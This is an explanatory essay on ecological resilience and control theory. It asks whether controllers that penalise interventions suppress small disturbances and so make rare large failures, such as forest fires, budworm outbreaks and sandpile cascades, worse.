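# Do controllers that minimise interventions weaken a system's capacity to recover?

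## What are a controller, an intervention and the capacity to recover?

A controller is a person, a rule or a program that observes a system and acts on it to keep it near some goal. Examples include a thermostat, a fire service, the operators of a power grid, and the machine-learning programs that researchers now train to run grids. Acting costs money, and large actions, such as shutting down a plant or sending a thousand firefighters into a forest, cost the most, so the people who design or employ a controller often reward it for keeping them rare. One way to earn that reward is to stop every small problem early. The question is whether a controller that does this leaves the system less able to survive or recover from a large problem.

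The suspicion that controllers that minimise interventions might weaken a system's capacity to recover comes from ecology. In *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, Holling (1973) called it "at least conceivable" that managers raise the chance of extinctions when they aim for the largest steady catch of fish, or for a water supply that never fluctuates. Much of the later argument depends on what he meant by resilience and on a few other terms, which one example can introduce.

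### A raft with a skipper

*Sustainability, Stability, and Resilience* (Ludwig, Walker and Holling, 1997) uses the example of a raft carrying people and a fixed weight on its deck. The raft tilts and settles when the passengers shift a little, but flips when they move too far or all at once. The heavier the weight, the smaller the movement needed to flip the raft, and past a certain weight it turns over whatever the passengers do.

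The boat's skipper is the controller. A disturbance is an event that pushes the system away from its usual state, here a wave or a passenger crossing the deck. An intervention is an action by the controller that changes what the system would otherwise have done, such as ordering the passenger back. An escalation is a costly intervention of last resort, here a call to the rescue boat. The weight on the deck is a slow variable, a quantity that changes gradually and sets how bad the next disturbance can be. Fuel in a forest and load on a power grid are also slow variables. Holling and Sundstrom (2015) make the stronger claim, in *Adaptive Management, a Personal History*, that the slow variables determine a system's resilience.

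Suppose the owner docks the skipper's pay for every call to the rescue boat. The skipper is then an intervention-minimising controller, meaning one whose objective penalises interventions or escalations. If only rescue calls are penalised, the skipper has a reason to order people back at the first tilt, since there is no penalty for orders and each may prevent a call. This is early suppression, which means stopping a disturbance while it is small. If the owner also docks pay for every order, the skipper has a reason to wait, and might adopt a threshold rule, which means doing nothing until some measured quantity, such as the angle of the deck, passes a set limit. People use "minimising interventions" for both cases, though they lead the skipper to behave in nearly opposite ways.

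Early suppression does the raft no direct harm, since a level raft is safer than a tilted one. It can do harm indirectly if the steadiness changes how the raft is loaded or how well people handle it. An owner who never sees the raft tilt may load more cargo. A skipper who never lets it lean does not learn how far it can lean, and passengers who have never had to shift their weight quickly will be bad at it. The raft could then capsize in a wave it would once have survived.

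Ludwig and colleagues add that better orders are only one remedy. Someone could also rebuild the raft from loosely coupled parts, so that a strong wave flips one and leaves the rest afloat. Such a raft might need less vigilance. If the bindings stiffen, the raft becomes brittle, and a part that flips can pull the next one over. This is the simplest example of a cascade, a chain of failures in which each failed part overloads its neighbours or, in a forest, ignites them.

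### Two meanings of resilience

In 1973 Holling distinguished stability from resilience, which ecologists had tended to treat as one property. He defined stability as a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, and counted a system as more stable the faster it returned and the less it fluctuated. He defined resilience as a system's ability to absorb change and still persist. In *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*, Holling (1996) called both properties resilience. Engineering resilience is how fast a system returns to its equilibrium after a small disturbance. Ecological resilience is how large a disturbance it can take before it moves to a different lasting state.

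Resilience is usually pictured as a ball in a landscape of valleys. Each valley is a basin of attraction, the set of positions from which the ball rolls back to the same low point. Steep walls return the ball quickly, which means high engineering resilience. Ecological resilience is the distance from the low point to the nearest rim. A push that carries the ball over the rim causes a regime shift, a lasting move from one stable state to another. Slow variables reshape the landscape, so a valley can shrink without visibly moving the ball.

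Lake Michigan's trout fishery is an example. The annual catch of lake trout fluctuated around six million pounds from 1898 to 1940 and was higher for the next four years. Then the population collapsed, almost to extinction by the 1950s. The trigger was probably the sea lamprey, a parasitic fish that had spread through the Great Lakes after the Welland Canal was built, although lampreys were still few when the trout collapsed. In Holling's reading, decades of heavy fishing had already brought the population close to the edge of its basin, and something else would have pushed it over if the lamprey had not. Removing the cause does not always undo such a shift. He cites a 17-year grazing experiment on dry rangeland in the western United States, where grass did not come back even after the cattle were gone, once shrubs and trees had grown dense enough to take most of the water.

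Holling's best general evidence in 1973 that the two kinds of resilience can differ in nature was an analysis of thirty years of survey data on the major forest insects of Canada. In harsh climates, insect numbers swung widely but the populations survived extreme years. Populations in mild climates were steadier but coped worse with chance extremes. These regions differ in many ways, and the populations evolved under their climates. The comparison therefore shows that steadier populations can be less robust, but not whether a manager who imposes steadiness for a few decades would make a population less robust.

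Even ecological resilience doesn't cover whether people can restore a system after a disturbance too large for it to withstand. Schweitzer (2026), in *Resilience*, treats the capacity to withstand shocks and the capacity to recover from them as separate dimensions, and notes that breakdown is fast while recovery is slow and uses up resources. Here, recovery capacity means ecological resilience together with the reserves, knowledge and skills that people need to restore the system after a large disturbance. In the raft example, it includes the crew who know how to right the raft.

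### A system that recovers fast and breaks easily

A single equation can hold both kinds of resilience. Write x for the distance of the system from its usual state, so that x = 0 is the equilibrium, and let x change over time according to

dx/dt = −kx(1 − x²/w²)

where k and w are positive numbers. Close to zero the term x²/w² is tiny and the equation is almost dx/dt = −kx, so that any displacement shrinks by a fixed proportion per unit of time. A larger k means a quicker return, and k therefore measures engineering resilience. The bracket changes sign at x = w. Inside that limit the system drifts back to zero; outside it, dx/dt has the same sign as x and the system moves further away. The basin of attraction runs from −w to w, and w, the limit of what the system can survive, measures its ecological resilience.

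The equation has an exact solution. Inside the basin, the ratio x²/(w² − x²) shrinks to e^(−2kt) times its initial value after time t, which gives the return times below for two systems.

| | k | w | Time to fall from 0.1 to 0.01 | Time to fall from 0.3 to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, narrow system | 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | never |
| Slow, wide system | 0.5 | 1 | 4.6 | 6.9 |

After a push of 0.3 the narrow system starts moving outwards at a rate of 0.75 and does not come back. (In this equation it runs off to infinity, which no forest or grid can do. Ludwig and colleagues raise the same complaint about a similar equation and turn to models with a second stable state, where the ball ends up in another valley. For the present purpose only the failure to return matters.)

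Suppose a controller encounters pushes of about 0.1 and measures its performance by how quickly the system settles. If its actions gradually turned the wide system into the narrow one, the settling time would fall from 4.6 to 1.2, a large improvement by that measure, but the largest push the system could recover from would shrink by a factor of five. Even a push of 0.199, just below the narrow system's limit, dies away there in about 2.6 time units, sooner than a push half that size does in the wide system.

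The 1973 paper proposed two measures of resilience that would have detected the loss. One is the size of the basin. The other is the height of the lowest point of its rim above the equilibrium, which indicates how much the forces on the system would have to change before the basin disappeared. In this equation, that height is kw²/4, which is 0.02 for the narrow system and 0.125 for the wide one. The height depends on the speed of return, through k, but more strongly on w.

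In principle, the controller could work out w without ever crossing it, because at a displacement x the pull back towards zero is weaker than the simple rule −kx predicts, by the fraction x²/w². In the narrow system that shortfall is 25 per cent at a displacement of 0.1 but only 1 per cent at 0.02, where ordinary measurement noise would hide it. A controller that stops every disturbance at 0.02 therefore never measures the mid-sized displacements it would need to estimate the edge of the basin.

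One objection is that the example sets k and w independently, whereas in nature they may be linked. Ludwig and colleagues study an equation of the same family in which one parameter governs both. A simple form with that property is dx/dt = −rx + x³, which is the equation above with k = r and w = √r. In this form, halving the basin cuts the speed of return to a quarter. Slow recovery from small pushes is then a useful warning that the basin is shrinking, and ecologists, who call it critical slowing down, use it that way. The warning works only if whatever shrinks the basin also weakens the pull. A controller can separate the two, since its own corrections may supply much of the pull. The system can then keep returning quickly from small pushes while its basin shrinks.

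### The spruce budworm and the pathology of control

Ecologists came to take the worry seriously because of the eastern spruce budworm, a moth whose larvae eat the needles of fir and spruce across eastern Canada. For decades at a time the insect is so rare that surveyors barely find it. Then its numbers rise by several orders of magnitude and it kills mature balsam fir over huge areas. According to Holling's 1973 account, birds, parasites and other natural enemies keep budworm numbers low between outbreaks, and an outbreak needs both a mature fir forest and a run of dry years. The outbreak then clears the old fir, so spruce and birch can grow where fir would otherwise outcompete them. Holling called this forest highly unstable and, because of that instability, enormously resilient.

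In a mathematical model that Ludwig and colleagues describe, budworm density is the fast variable and forest growth is the slow one. In a young forest, budworm density has one stable level, which is low. As the trees grow, a second, high stable level appears, and the basin around the low level shrinks until it vanishes and density jumps to the high level. Cutting the foliage back slightly does not reverse the jump. Density drops again only after the forest has declined far below the point at which the outbreak began, a lag called hysteresis.

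From the early 1950s, New Brunswick sprayed its forests with insecticide from aircraft. The trees kept enough foliage to stay alive, and the pulp and paper industry survived and built more mills. But according to Holling's 1996 account, the spraying also left a moderate, persistent infestation in a forest that grew more uniform over larger areas, became more vulnerable to an outbreak worse than any seen before, and needed ever more vigilance. Agency staff believed the damage was under control and wood was plentiful, but a forest inventory in the late 1970s showed that there would not be enough timber to supply the existing mills, and the province rewrote its forest law.

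This case is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than its fame suggests. The crisis that followed was a timber shortage, and past harvesting contributed to it along with the budworm. An agency that sprays on this scale year after year is hardly minimising its interventions, and damping an outbreak is different from catching a small one early. The biology is also in dispute. *Paradigms in Eastern Spruce Budworm (Lepidoptera: Tortricidae) Population Ecology* (Pureswaran, Johns and colleagues, 2016) describes how a 1980s re-analysis of data from the 1940s outbreak challenged the idea of two stable levels. The rival account is that budworm numbers oscillate because of their interaction with natural enemies, and that weather and food supply only modify the cycle. Later work has supported parts of each account, and Pureswaran and colleagues find no broad consensus. If the oscillation account is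 right, a shrinking basin does not explain the outbreaks, though the mills still depended on continued spraying.

*Command and control and the pathology of natural resource management* (Holling and Meffe, 1996) made the general claim that a system loses resilience when managers reduce its range of natural variation, and called this loss a "pathology". Grazing shows how this could happen, and the example doesn't depend on the dispute about moths. Holling describes African grasslands where wild herds grazed in intense bursts with rests between them. The bursts favoured deep-rooted grasses that withstand drought, while the rests favoured grasses that are more productive but don't withstand it. Ranchers replaced the bursts with steady, moderate grazing. The productive grasses took over, yields rose for a time, and a drought that the old mixture would have survived could now turn the land to shrub.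 The slow variable here is the share of deep-rooted grass, which the variation in grazing had maintained.

Holling and Meffe also claimed that agencies that succeed at control cut their research and monitoring, concentrate on efficiency and lose touch with the system, while society comes to depend on the control and demands more of it. As a remedy, they proposed a "Golden Rule" that managers should retain critical types and ranges of natural variation. Applying the rule depends on knowing which variation is critical, which the rule does not itself specify.

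Holling himself supplied a counterexample. Birds and mammals flourish even though they hold their body temperature within a narrow band close to the lethal limit. He found that the range of internal temperatures animals can survive is about 40 degrees Celsius for cold-blooded land animals, 30 for cold-blooded water animals and 20 for warm-blooded ones. From this he concluded that reducing variability "inevitably" costs resilience in the part of the system under regulation, but "inevitably" is a strong word for a comparison of three groups. The other half of his argument, that the warm-blooded animal as a whole gains, seems more useful. It can stay active in heat and cold that would stop a lizard, and it regulates its temperature through five overlapping mechanisms, none especially efficient, so it doesn't depend on any single one. Tight control of one quantity can therefore coexist with a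 robust whole, so whether control weakens "the system" depends on which system is meant.

Twenty years later Cox (2016), in *The Pathology of Command and Control*, found that scholars had been stating the theory inconsistently and informally, including in the works that made it famous, and that nobody could test it reliably in that condition. He combined Holling and Meffe's paper with two other critiques of centralised management, by James Scott and James Acheson, into a diagram with 21 numbered arrows. The arrows form four paths:

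- Enabling: a central authority, confident experts and disempowered local people set the stage for a "technical fix".
- Panacea: managers apply the fix everywhere, and it fits some places badly.
- Suppression: managers simplify the system around one output and force it to match the simplification. It loses variety, then resilience, and then degrades.
- Lock-in: investment and habit lead managers to answer the damage with more of the same.

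The suppression path is the relevant one here, and Cox's diagram shows that it is ambiguous. For Holling and Meffe, the simplified system becomes fragile and a disturbance then damages it, whereas for Scott, control removes functions that the system needs, so it decays even without a disturbance. Only the first account predicts that a managed system will look healthy until a disturbance hits it. Cox also records a standard counter-argument, that managing for one goal can protect everything the goal depends on, as when protecting a single species preserves its whole habitat. He denies that the theory favours doing without control. Some control is part of any governance, and the open question is how much and what kind.

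### The hypothesis in testable links

None of these works is about a controller with an explicit penalty on interventions. The managers Holling described wanted steady yields, and Cox's theory is about centralised bureaucracies. The claim about intervention-minimising controllers is narrower, and it is true only if three links all hold.

1. **From objective to behaviour.** The penalty on interventions or escalations leads the controller to suppress disturbances early. This fails if small actions carry a penalty too and the controller responds by waiting, or if it cannot detect disturbances while they are small.
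2. **From behaviour to a changed condition.** Early suppression changes a slow variable (cargo on the raft, deep-rooted grass on the range), the information that the controller has about the system, or the skills of the people who would have to step in. This fails if the slow variable does not respond to small disturbances, or if someone monitors it and maintains it by other means.
3. **From the changed condition to the outcome.** The change makes large disturbances worse or recovery from them harder. This fails if the large disturbances are so violent that the slow variable hardly matters, or if the reserves for recovery lie outside the controller's reach.

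Each link needs its own evidence. The New Brunswick history bears on the second and third links but hardly on the first, because nobody there was penalised for each intervention. A simulated controller that learns to act early establishes only the first. Even if all three links hold in a system, early suppression could still be the right policy if the small disturbances it prevents would together have done more harm than the rare large one it makes worse.

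## When does minimising interventions lead a controller to suppress small disturbances?

A penalty on interventions leads to early suppression only if it falls mainly on the large ones, as it does for the skipper who loses pay only for rescue calls. Cost functions make this exact. Let x_t be the system's distance from its target in period t. Let a_t be 1 if the controller takes a small action in that period and 0 if it does not, and let e_t record escalations in the same way. The owner can ask the controller to minimise the expected value, E, of any of these sums over time:

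| Objective | Quantity to minimise | If the controller suppresses | If it leaves the disturbance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest actions of any kind | E Σ (a_t + e_t) | 1 | 0.1 |
| Fewest escalations | E Σ e_t | 0 | 0.1 |
| Smallest deviation | E Σ x_t² | smaller | larger |

The last two columns describe one small disturbance that a single action would stop and that otherwise has a 10 per cent chance of escalating. A controller that counts all actions leaves it alone, because intervening now takes one action for certain, while waiting has only a 10 per cent chance of requiring one. A controller that counts only escalations suppresses it, because it doesn't count the small action. A controller that minimises deviation also suppresses it, and would do so even if the disturbance could never escalate. Holling's managers, who wanted steady yields, had something like this last objective.

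Most real objectives penalise both small actions and escalations. If the penalty is c for a small action and K for an escalation, and the chance of escalation is p, the controller should suppress a disturbance when p exceeds c/K. With c = 1 and K = 20, it should suppress anything with more than a 5 per cent chance of escalating. If small actions carry no penalty, it should suppress everything that could conceivably escalate. If the two penalties are equal, it should never suppress early. The result also depends on what counts as one intervention. A large fire can take hundreds of separate dispatches, so a fire service that minimises total dispatches may still favour early suppression.

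When a controller is penalised for escalations, how early it should act also depends on how the disturbance grows and how often it is checked. The controller could wait until just before the limit if the disturbance grew smoothly under constant watch, but it needs a margin if the disturbance can jump between checks. Suppose an escalation happens at a displacement of 1, and the displacement changes between checks by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.3. A rule that acts when the chance of passing the limit by the next check exceeds 5 per cent will act at about 0.5. With checks four times as frequent, it can wait until about 0.75. More frequent checks therefore let a controller leave more disturbances alone at the same risk per check.

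### Threshold rules and event-triggered control

Engineers have studied the first objective for decades, usually to save fuel, battery life or network capacity. The simplest version is a threshold rule. In *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems*, Bernhardsson and Åström (1999) analysed a state that wanders at random, with a variance that grows by 1 per unit of time. They compared a controller that corrects the state at regular intervals with one that does nothing until the state reaches a distance d from zero, then resets it at once. The threshold controller acts every d² time units on average and holds the variance of the state to d²/6. A periodic controller that acts equally often leaves a variance 4.7 times as large. Part of that gap comes from the instantaneous reset, and the ratio falls to 3 when the periodic controller can use resets too.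 The threshold rule has a greater advantage in unstable first-order systems, and *Optimal sampling and performance comparison of periodic and event based impulse control* (2012) also reports an advantage for a class of second-order systems.

These formulas also show what a price on each action does. If an action costs θ, the threshold rule costs d²/6 + θ/d² per unit of time, which is lowest at d = (6θ)^(1/4). At θ = 1 the best threshold is about 1.6. Raising the price to 16 doubles the threshold and makes actions four times rarer. So this kind of penalty makes the controller leave larger disturbances alone, which is the opposite of early suppression. (Some learned grid controllers follow a similar rule and stay idle until the load on a line passes a set limit.)

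Nishida and Okano (2026), in *Linear Quadratic Control With Event-Based Control Actions*, treat the same trade-off for systems with many variables. They seek to minimise the sum of the squared deviation, the squared effort and a penalty θ for every period in which the controller acts. Finding the exact optimum is generally too hard, because the number of possible schedules doubles with each extra period. Their method compares all 2^h schedules for the next h periods and assumes periodic control after that. They prove that the deviations stay bounded on average and that the total is no higher than under periodic control with the chosen interval, and strictly lower under further conditions. The proofs require a known linear model and Gaussian noise. The controller also fixes the timing of its actions for h periods at a time, so it may respond late to a disturbance that arrives just after it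 has chosen a schedule.

A linear system under such a controller recovers from a disturbance of any size, so its basin of attraction has no edge. These guarantees therefore concern engineering resilience and can't show whether ecological resilience has changed.

Threshold rules are a type of event-triggered control, which *Periodic event-triggered control* (Heemels, Postoyan and colleagues, 2015) motivates as a way to act only when a system "really needs attention". Many event-triggered controllers still correct small disturbances. In a common design, the controller keeps applying its last command until the state differs from its last measured value by more than a fraction σ of the state's current size, then sends a new command. This reduces the number of messages, but the permitted error shrinks as the state approaches zero, so the controller still intervenes to correct small deviations.

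*Dynamic Triggering Mechanisms for Event-Triggered Control* (2013) sets out two conditions for the guarantees of such designs. The underlying controller must tolerate measurement errors, and there must be some minimum time between actions, because otherwise the rule could trigger infinitely many in a finite time. In one simulated example in *Event-triggered control of nonlinear systems from data* (2025), where σ is 0.0045, the guaranteed minimum is only about 0.00007 time units. *Observer-Based Event-Triggered Control of Infinite-Dimensional Linear Systems* (2026) proves that, for some systems with infinitely many modes of motion, no triggering rule can guarantee a minimum gap that is independent of the disturbance. In its example, the first gap shrank from 0.16 for the slowest mode to 0.0015 for the 200th, although the system remained stable.

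A fixed error threshold comes closer to leaving small disturbances alone, but gives a correspondingly weaker guarantee. *Risk-Aware Stability, Ultimate Boundedness, and Positive Invariance* (2022) presents such rules for linear systems under random disturbances. The rules guarantee, in a sense that allows for risk, that the state stays within a certain distance of the target, but they don't bring it all the way back.

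### Hands-off control

*Maximum Hands-Off Control* (Nagahara, Quevedo and Nešić, 2014) takes the first objective furthest. The controller must bring the system to its target by a fixed deadline while acting for the least total time. A train that coasts between stations is an everyday example. The strength of the control must be limited, here to |u| ≤ 1, because otherwise a shorter, stronger push would always beat a longer one and no best control would exist.

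For a linear system, the control that intervenes least is always fully on in one direction, fully on in the other, or off. Engineers can find it by solving the much easier problem of minimising total fuel. This requires that each actuator alone can steer the system and that the system's matrix is invertible. Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Sparsity in control problems*, that the second condition excludes a mass sliding without friction. They also note that the theory covers a fixed deadline, and that extending it to indefinite operation remains an open problem. Replanning repeatedly as time passes can produce a controller that acts often, even when each plan is sparse.

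Nagahara and colleagues' feedback version guarantees that the controller acts for at most a chosen fraction r of the time. It measures the state at intervals and runs a precomputed plan in between. The state stays bounded if the disturbances are small enough, and how small they must be depends on r. In the unstable system dx/dt = x + u + d, where u is the control and d is the disturbance, even full control cannot bring x back once it passes 1. If the system starts at zero and the controller measures it once per time unit, the theorem covers disturbances of up to 0.23 when the controller may act half the time, but only up to 0.055 when it may act a tenth of the time. These are sufficient conditions, so the real system might withstand somewhat larger disturbances. Still, a strict limit on action can reduce the disturbances a controller is guaranteed to withstand, even if it never suppresses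 small disturbances early, because it may act too little.

### When suppression adds to later costs

Suppose that suppressing a disturbance early causes a loss of 1, and that leaving it alone carries a 10 per cent chance of an escalation that causes a loss of 20. Leaving it alone then has an expected loss of 2, so suppression is better. Now suppose each suppression also adds 0.05 to the expected loss in each of the next 50 periods, perhaps because fuel builds up. Without discounting, that adds 2.5 and raises the expected loss from suppression to 3.5, which is 1.5 more than the expected loss from leaving the disturbance alone.

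A controller with a discount factor of 0.9 gives a cost t periods ahead a weight of 0.9^t. The later costs then fall to 0.05 × (0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^50), or about 0.45, and suppression has the lower total cost by 0.55. The two choices have equal total costs at a discount factor of about 0.958, which corresponds to a discount rate of about 4.4 per cent a year if each period is a year.

The numbers are invented, but they show what happens when one disturbance arrives in every period and the controller always makes the same choice:

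| Period | Cost in that period, suppressing | Cost in that period, leaving alone | Total so far, suppressing | Total so far, leaving alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2 | 1.00 | 2 |
| 21 | 2.00 | 2 | 31.50 | 42 |
| 41 | 3.00 | 2 | 82.00 | 82 |
| 100 | 3.50 | 2 | 286.25 | 200 |

Before period 41, suppression has the lower total workload. If the controller gives up suppression after period 100, its workload first rises from 3.5 to 4.5, because it now handles the escalations as well as the burden left by earlier suppressions. The switch takes another 41 periods to make up for this increase. A manager with a short horizon would therefore start suppressing and then refuse to stop. Cox's lock-in path relies on habit and investment to explain why managers persist, but in this example the short-term difference in workload is enough to explain it.

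### Short horizons, missing variables and other people's costs

In the example, a controller may wrongly suppress a disturbance if its horizon is too short. Without discounting, a single suppression appears worthwhile if the controller counts fewer than 20 periods of later costs. Discounting can make the horizon shorter than it appears. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a controller that acts every five minutes gives a cost one day ahead about 5.5 per cent of its full weight and a cost one week ahead almost none. Discounting can still be justified, and suppression can be the right choice, if the owner cares less about later costs or the system may not last 50 periods.

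A long horizon does not help if the model omits the slow variable, here the build-up of fuel. The controller still compares 1 intervention to suppress a small fire with an expected 2 if it lets the fire burn, so it suppresses. When interventions later increase, the model has no variable linking the increase to earlier suppression, so the increase may wrongly seem to strengthen the case for suppression. If fuel builds up and the chance that a small fire escalates rises from 10 to 15 per cent, suppression appears to save 2 interventions instead of 1.

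Even when the controller's model is accurate, its reward may leave something out. If the extra loss of 0.05 per period comes from more frequent escalations, each still causing a loss of 20, the chance of an escalation rises by 0.25 percentage points per period. Over 50 periods, that adds an expected 0.125 escalations, more than the 0.1 that suppression prevented. A controller that counts only escalations would therefore leave the disturbance alone, given a long enough horizon. But if escalations become more severe rather than more frequent, the count includes the reduction from suppression and omits the added harm. Penalising escalations is therefore not inherently short-sighted, but it can be if the penalty ignores their severity.

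Even with a complete model and a long horizon, a controller will still suppress small disturbances if the later costs fall on someone else, such as a successor or a neighbouring district. In the example, an agency that bears less than 40 per cent of the later costs still gains by suppressing. Shifting costs can also give a local agency a reason to suppress too little, as when a national emergency fund pays for escalations while the agency pays for small actions.

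All three conditions matter only if suppressing small disturbances leads to more interventions later. If it doesn't, suppression is the right choice, and both short-sighted and far-sighted controllers will make it.

### The reply from optimal control

A control theorist can answer that none of this is a fault of minimising interventions. An optimal controller with the right model and horizon would count the later costs and leave the disturbance alone. The standard way to do so is to include the slow variable s in the state and let V(x, s) stand for the lowest expected cost from that state onwards:

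V(x, s) = min { cost now + γ E[V(x′, s′)] }

Here γ is the discount factor, x′ and s′ are the next period's values, and the minimum runs over the available actions. If suppression raises s′, it also raises the last term, and this increase counts against suppression. In the undiscounted example, the increase is 2.5, so the controller suppresses only when the immediate saving exceeds 2.5.

De Lara (2019), in *A Mathematical Framework for Resilience*, treats resilience as a control problem. He calls a state resilient if some strategy, using only the information available at each moment, can steer the system's whole future path into an acceptable set. The acceptable set can limit how often the system leaves its normal range, and these exits could be counted as escalations. He then proposes minimising cost among the resilient strategies only. An optimal controller that merely minimises expected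 cost will give up recovery capacity whenever doing so lowers that cost, whereas one under De Lara's constraint may not.

I think this reply is correct as mathematics, but it asks a great deal of whoever builds the controller.

Someone must know which slow variable matters and be able to measure it. De Lara notes that a requirement on the whole path can become a requirement on each period if the state includes a record of the past, but such records grow quickly. If each suppression changes the odds for 50 periods, the controller's record must show which of the last 50 periods it acted in, and there are about 10^15 possible combinations. A single measurement of fuel could replace that record, if someone has worked out that fuel carries the effect. De Lara concedes that his framework is so general that it is difficult to propose solution methods. The usual method, dynamic programming, relies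 on shocks being independent from one period to the next.

The controller's builders also have to estimate how much each suppression changes the chance of escalation, and the effect is very small. To distinguish a 10 per cent chance from a 10.25 per cent chance at 5 per cent significance and 80 per cent power, they would need more than 200,000 observations of each. Comparing whole policies takes less data. In the version where escalations become more frequent, permanent suppression leads to an escalation in 12.5 per cent of periods, compared with 10 per cent when disturbances are left alone. Detecting that difference still takes about 2,500 periods under each policy. Fire managers deciding whether to let an ignition burn cannot wait that long, so they have to estimate the later consequences from a physical model of how fuel accumulates and burns.

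Finally, the controller has to bear enough of those costs itself. In the example, an agency that bears less than 40 per cent of them would keep suppressing even with a perfect model and an unlimited horizon, because suppression would be optimal given the costs it bears.

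## How can preventing small failures make the rare ones larger?

The worked example in which suppression backfired relied on the assumption that each suppression makes later disturbances slightly worse. The sandpile model shows one way this can happen. The physicists Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld introduced it in 1987 as a simple model of cascades. Counting what enters and leaves the system is almost enough to explain the effect.

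### How the sandpile works

Picture a large network in which every node has three neighbours and can hold up to two grains of sand. The sand stands for any load that can build up, such as fuel in a forest or demand on a power grid. Each round goes as follows:

1. One grain lands on a random node.
2. If that node now holds three grains, it topples, which means that it sends one grain to each neighbour. Otherwise the round ends.
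3. Each grain that moves has a small chance, ε, of disappearing on the way.
4. Any neighbour that now holds three grains topples in turn, and so on until every node holds two or fewer.

The size of a cascade is the number of topplings in it. Sand can disappear only while it is moving from a toppled node to another, so the load grows whenever no nodes are toppling.

A node is full when it holds two grains. If few nodes are full, a cascade soon runs out of nodes to topple, less sand leaves than arrives, and the load rises. If too many are full, a cascade spreads through much of the network and removes a lot of sand, so the load falls. In a huge network with a tiny ε, these two tendencies keep the load at the critical state, where each toppling causes one more on average. Physicists call this self-organised criticality because it happens without tuning. The chance of a cascade of size s then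 falls as s^(−3/2), which is a power law. Cascades of at least 10,000 topplings are only about 10 times rarer than cascades of at least 100.

Many different mechanisms produce power laws, as Newman explains in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*. The power laws that researchers have reported in the sizes of forest fires, blackouts and earthquakes are therefore weak evidence that these systems work like sandpiles, though some researchers took them as a sign of this. Showing that a system has this mechanism requires separate evidence.

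### A controller that prevents cascades

Noël, Brummitt and D'Souza (2013), in *Controlling Self-Organizing Dynamics on Networks Using Models that Self-Organize*, added a controller to this model. It decides only what kind of node each grain lands on, and cannot change the network, the toppling rule or ε. With probability μ, the grain lands on a full node and starts a cascade; otherwise, it lands on a node with room to spare. They liken a high μ to lighting fires in fire-prone areas, and a low μ to extinguishing every forest fire or building a grid that suppresses every blackout. The comparison is loose, because this controller steers load and never stops a failure already under way. But sand steered to a node with room stays in the network, much as fuel stays in the forest after a crew puts out a fire.

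In the long run, as much sand must leave as arrives. One grain arrives per round. Each toppling sends out three grains, each of which disappears with probability ε, so a toppling removes 3ε grains on average. If ⟨s⟩ is the mean cascade size over all rounds, with quiet rounds counted as zero, then

3ε⟨s⟩ = 1

The controller's setting μ does not appear in this equation. With ε = 0.05, the network averages 1/0.15, or about 6.7, topplings per round whatever the controller does. The controller can change only how those topplings are spread over time. Cascades happen in a fraction μ of rounds, so their average size is 1/(3εμ).

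| With ε = 0.05 | μ = 0.99 | μ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds with a cascade | 99% | 5% |
| Mean topplings per round | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Mean size of the cascades that happen | 6.7 | 133 |
| Further topplings that each toppling causes (after the first) | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Rounds in which at least 100 nodes topple | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| Rounds in which at least 1,000 nodes topple | practically none | 0.14% |

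The last three rows follow from Noël and colleagues' approximation of how a cascade spreads, which closely matches their simulations of a million nodes.

The fourth row shows why a low μ pushes the network towards the critical state. Suppose the controller has been running at μ = 0.99 and switches to 0.05. At first the cascades are rare and small, so only about 0.05 grains leave for each one that arrives, and the rest pile up. Full nodes increasingly have full neighbours, so each toppling triggers more topplings, and cascades grow until the few that happen remove as much sand as arrives between them. By then each toppling causes an average of 0.99 more, just short of the critical value of 1. Someone who judged the controller soon after the switch would see far fewer cascades and no increase in their size.

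A controller that counts escalations but ignores their severity had the same problem. Here the count falls by 95 per cent, but the total number of topplings does not fall.

### When fewer, larger cascades are worse

Whether this matters depends on how damage grows with cascade size. If damage is proportional to size, so that a cascade of 1,000 topplings does as much harm as ten of 100, average damage is the same at every μ. Preventing cascades is then better if quiet rounds have any value of their own, as they do for a utility that earns money on uneventful days. If damage grows with the square of size, the formulas give an average damage per round about 220 times higher at μ = 0.05 than at μ = 0.99.

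Damage plausibly grows faster than size. A fire service can handle several small fires in succession with the same crews, but one enormous fire can exceed its capacity. Noël and colleagues tried two cost functions of this kind, each with a reward of 1 for every quiet round. In the first, each toppling costs 0.03 up to a size of 1,000 and 0.5 beyond that. In the second, a cascade of size s costs 0.01 × s^1.3. With cascade sizes approximated by a power law that cuts off at large sizes, the best settings were μ ≈ 0.38 and μ ≈ 0.24. At these settings, the controller still prevented a cascade in most rounds, but it would have done worse by preventing nearly all of them. The best μ rises as the cost of large cascades becomes steeper.

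A controller has limited power both to shrink cascades and to prevent them. At ε = 0.001, cascades average 333 in size even when the controller starts one in every round, because so little sand disappears per toppling. When the controller instead tries to avoid full nodes, this becomes harder as they spread. Noël and colleagues suggest a formula for the effort involved, in which reaching μ = 0 takes infinite force. One drawback of suppression, the rising effort, therefore appears well before any large cascade.

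### Triggering small failures on purpose

If preventing cascades lets load build up, triggering them early should release it. Cajueiro and Andrade (2013), in *Controlling self-organized criticality in complex networks*, tested this on two kinds of artificial network and on the wiring of the western United States power grid, which has 4,941 nodes. Their controller monitors the nodes with the most neighbours. When one of them is one grain short of toppling, the controller empties it and scatters its sand among the neighbours. Large avalanches became much less common, even counting those the controller triggered. Raising the share of monitored nodes from 5 to 10 per cent roughly doubled the interventions and reduced large avalanches further.

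Triggering random nodes at the same rate helped much less than targeting specific ones. On networks with a few highly connected hubs, the targeted method eliminated the largest avalanches, but on more uniform networks some remained. These sandpile models use a grid's wiring but none of its electrical physics, so they are weak evidence about real blackouts. *Controlling self-organized criticality in sandpile models* (2013) reports the same effect on a regular lattice and describes the controller's task as a trade-off between the burden of control and the risk of large events. A controller penalised for every cascade would have a reason never to trigger one.

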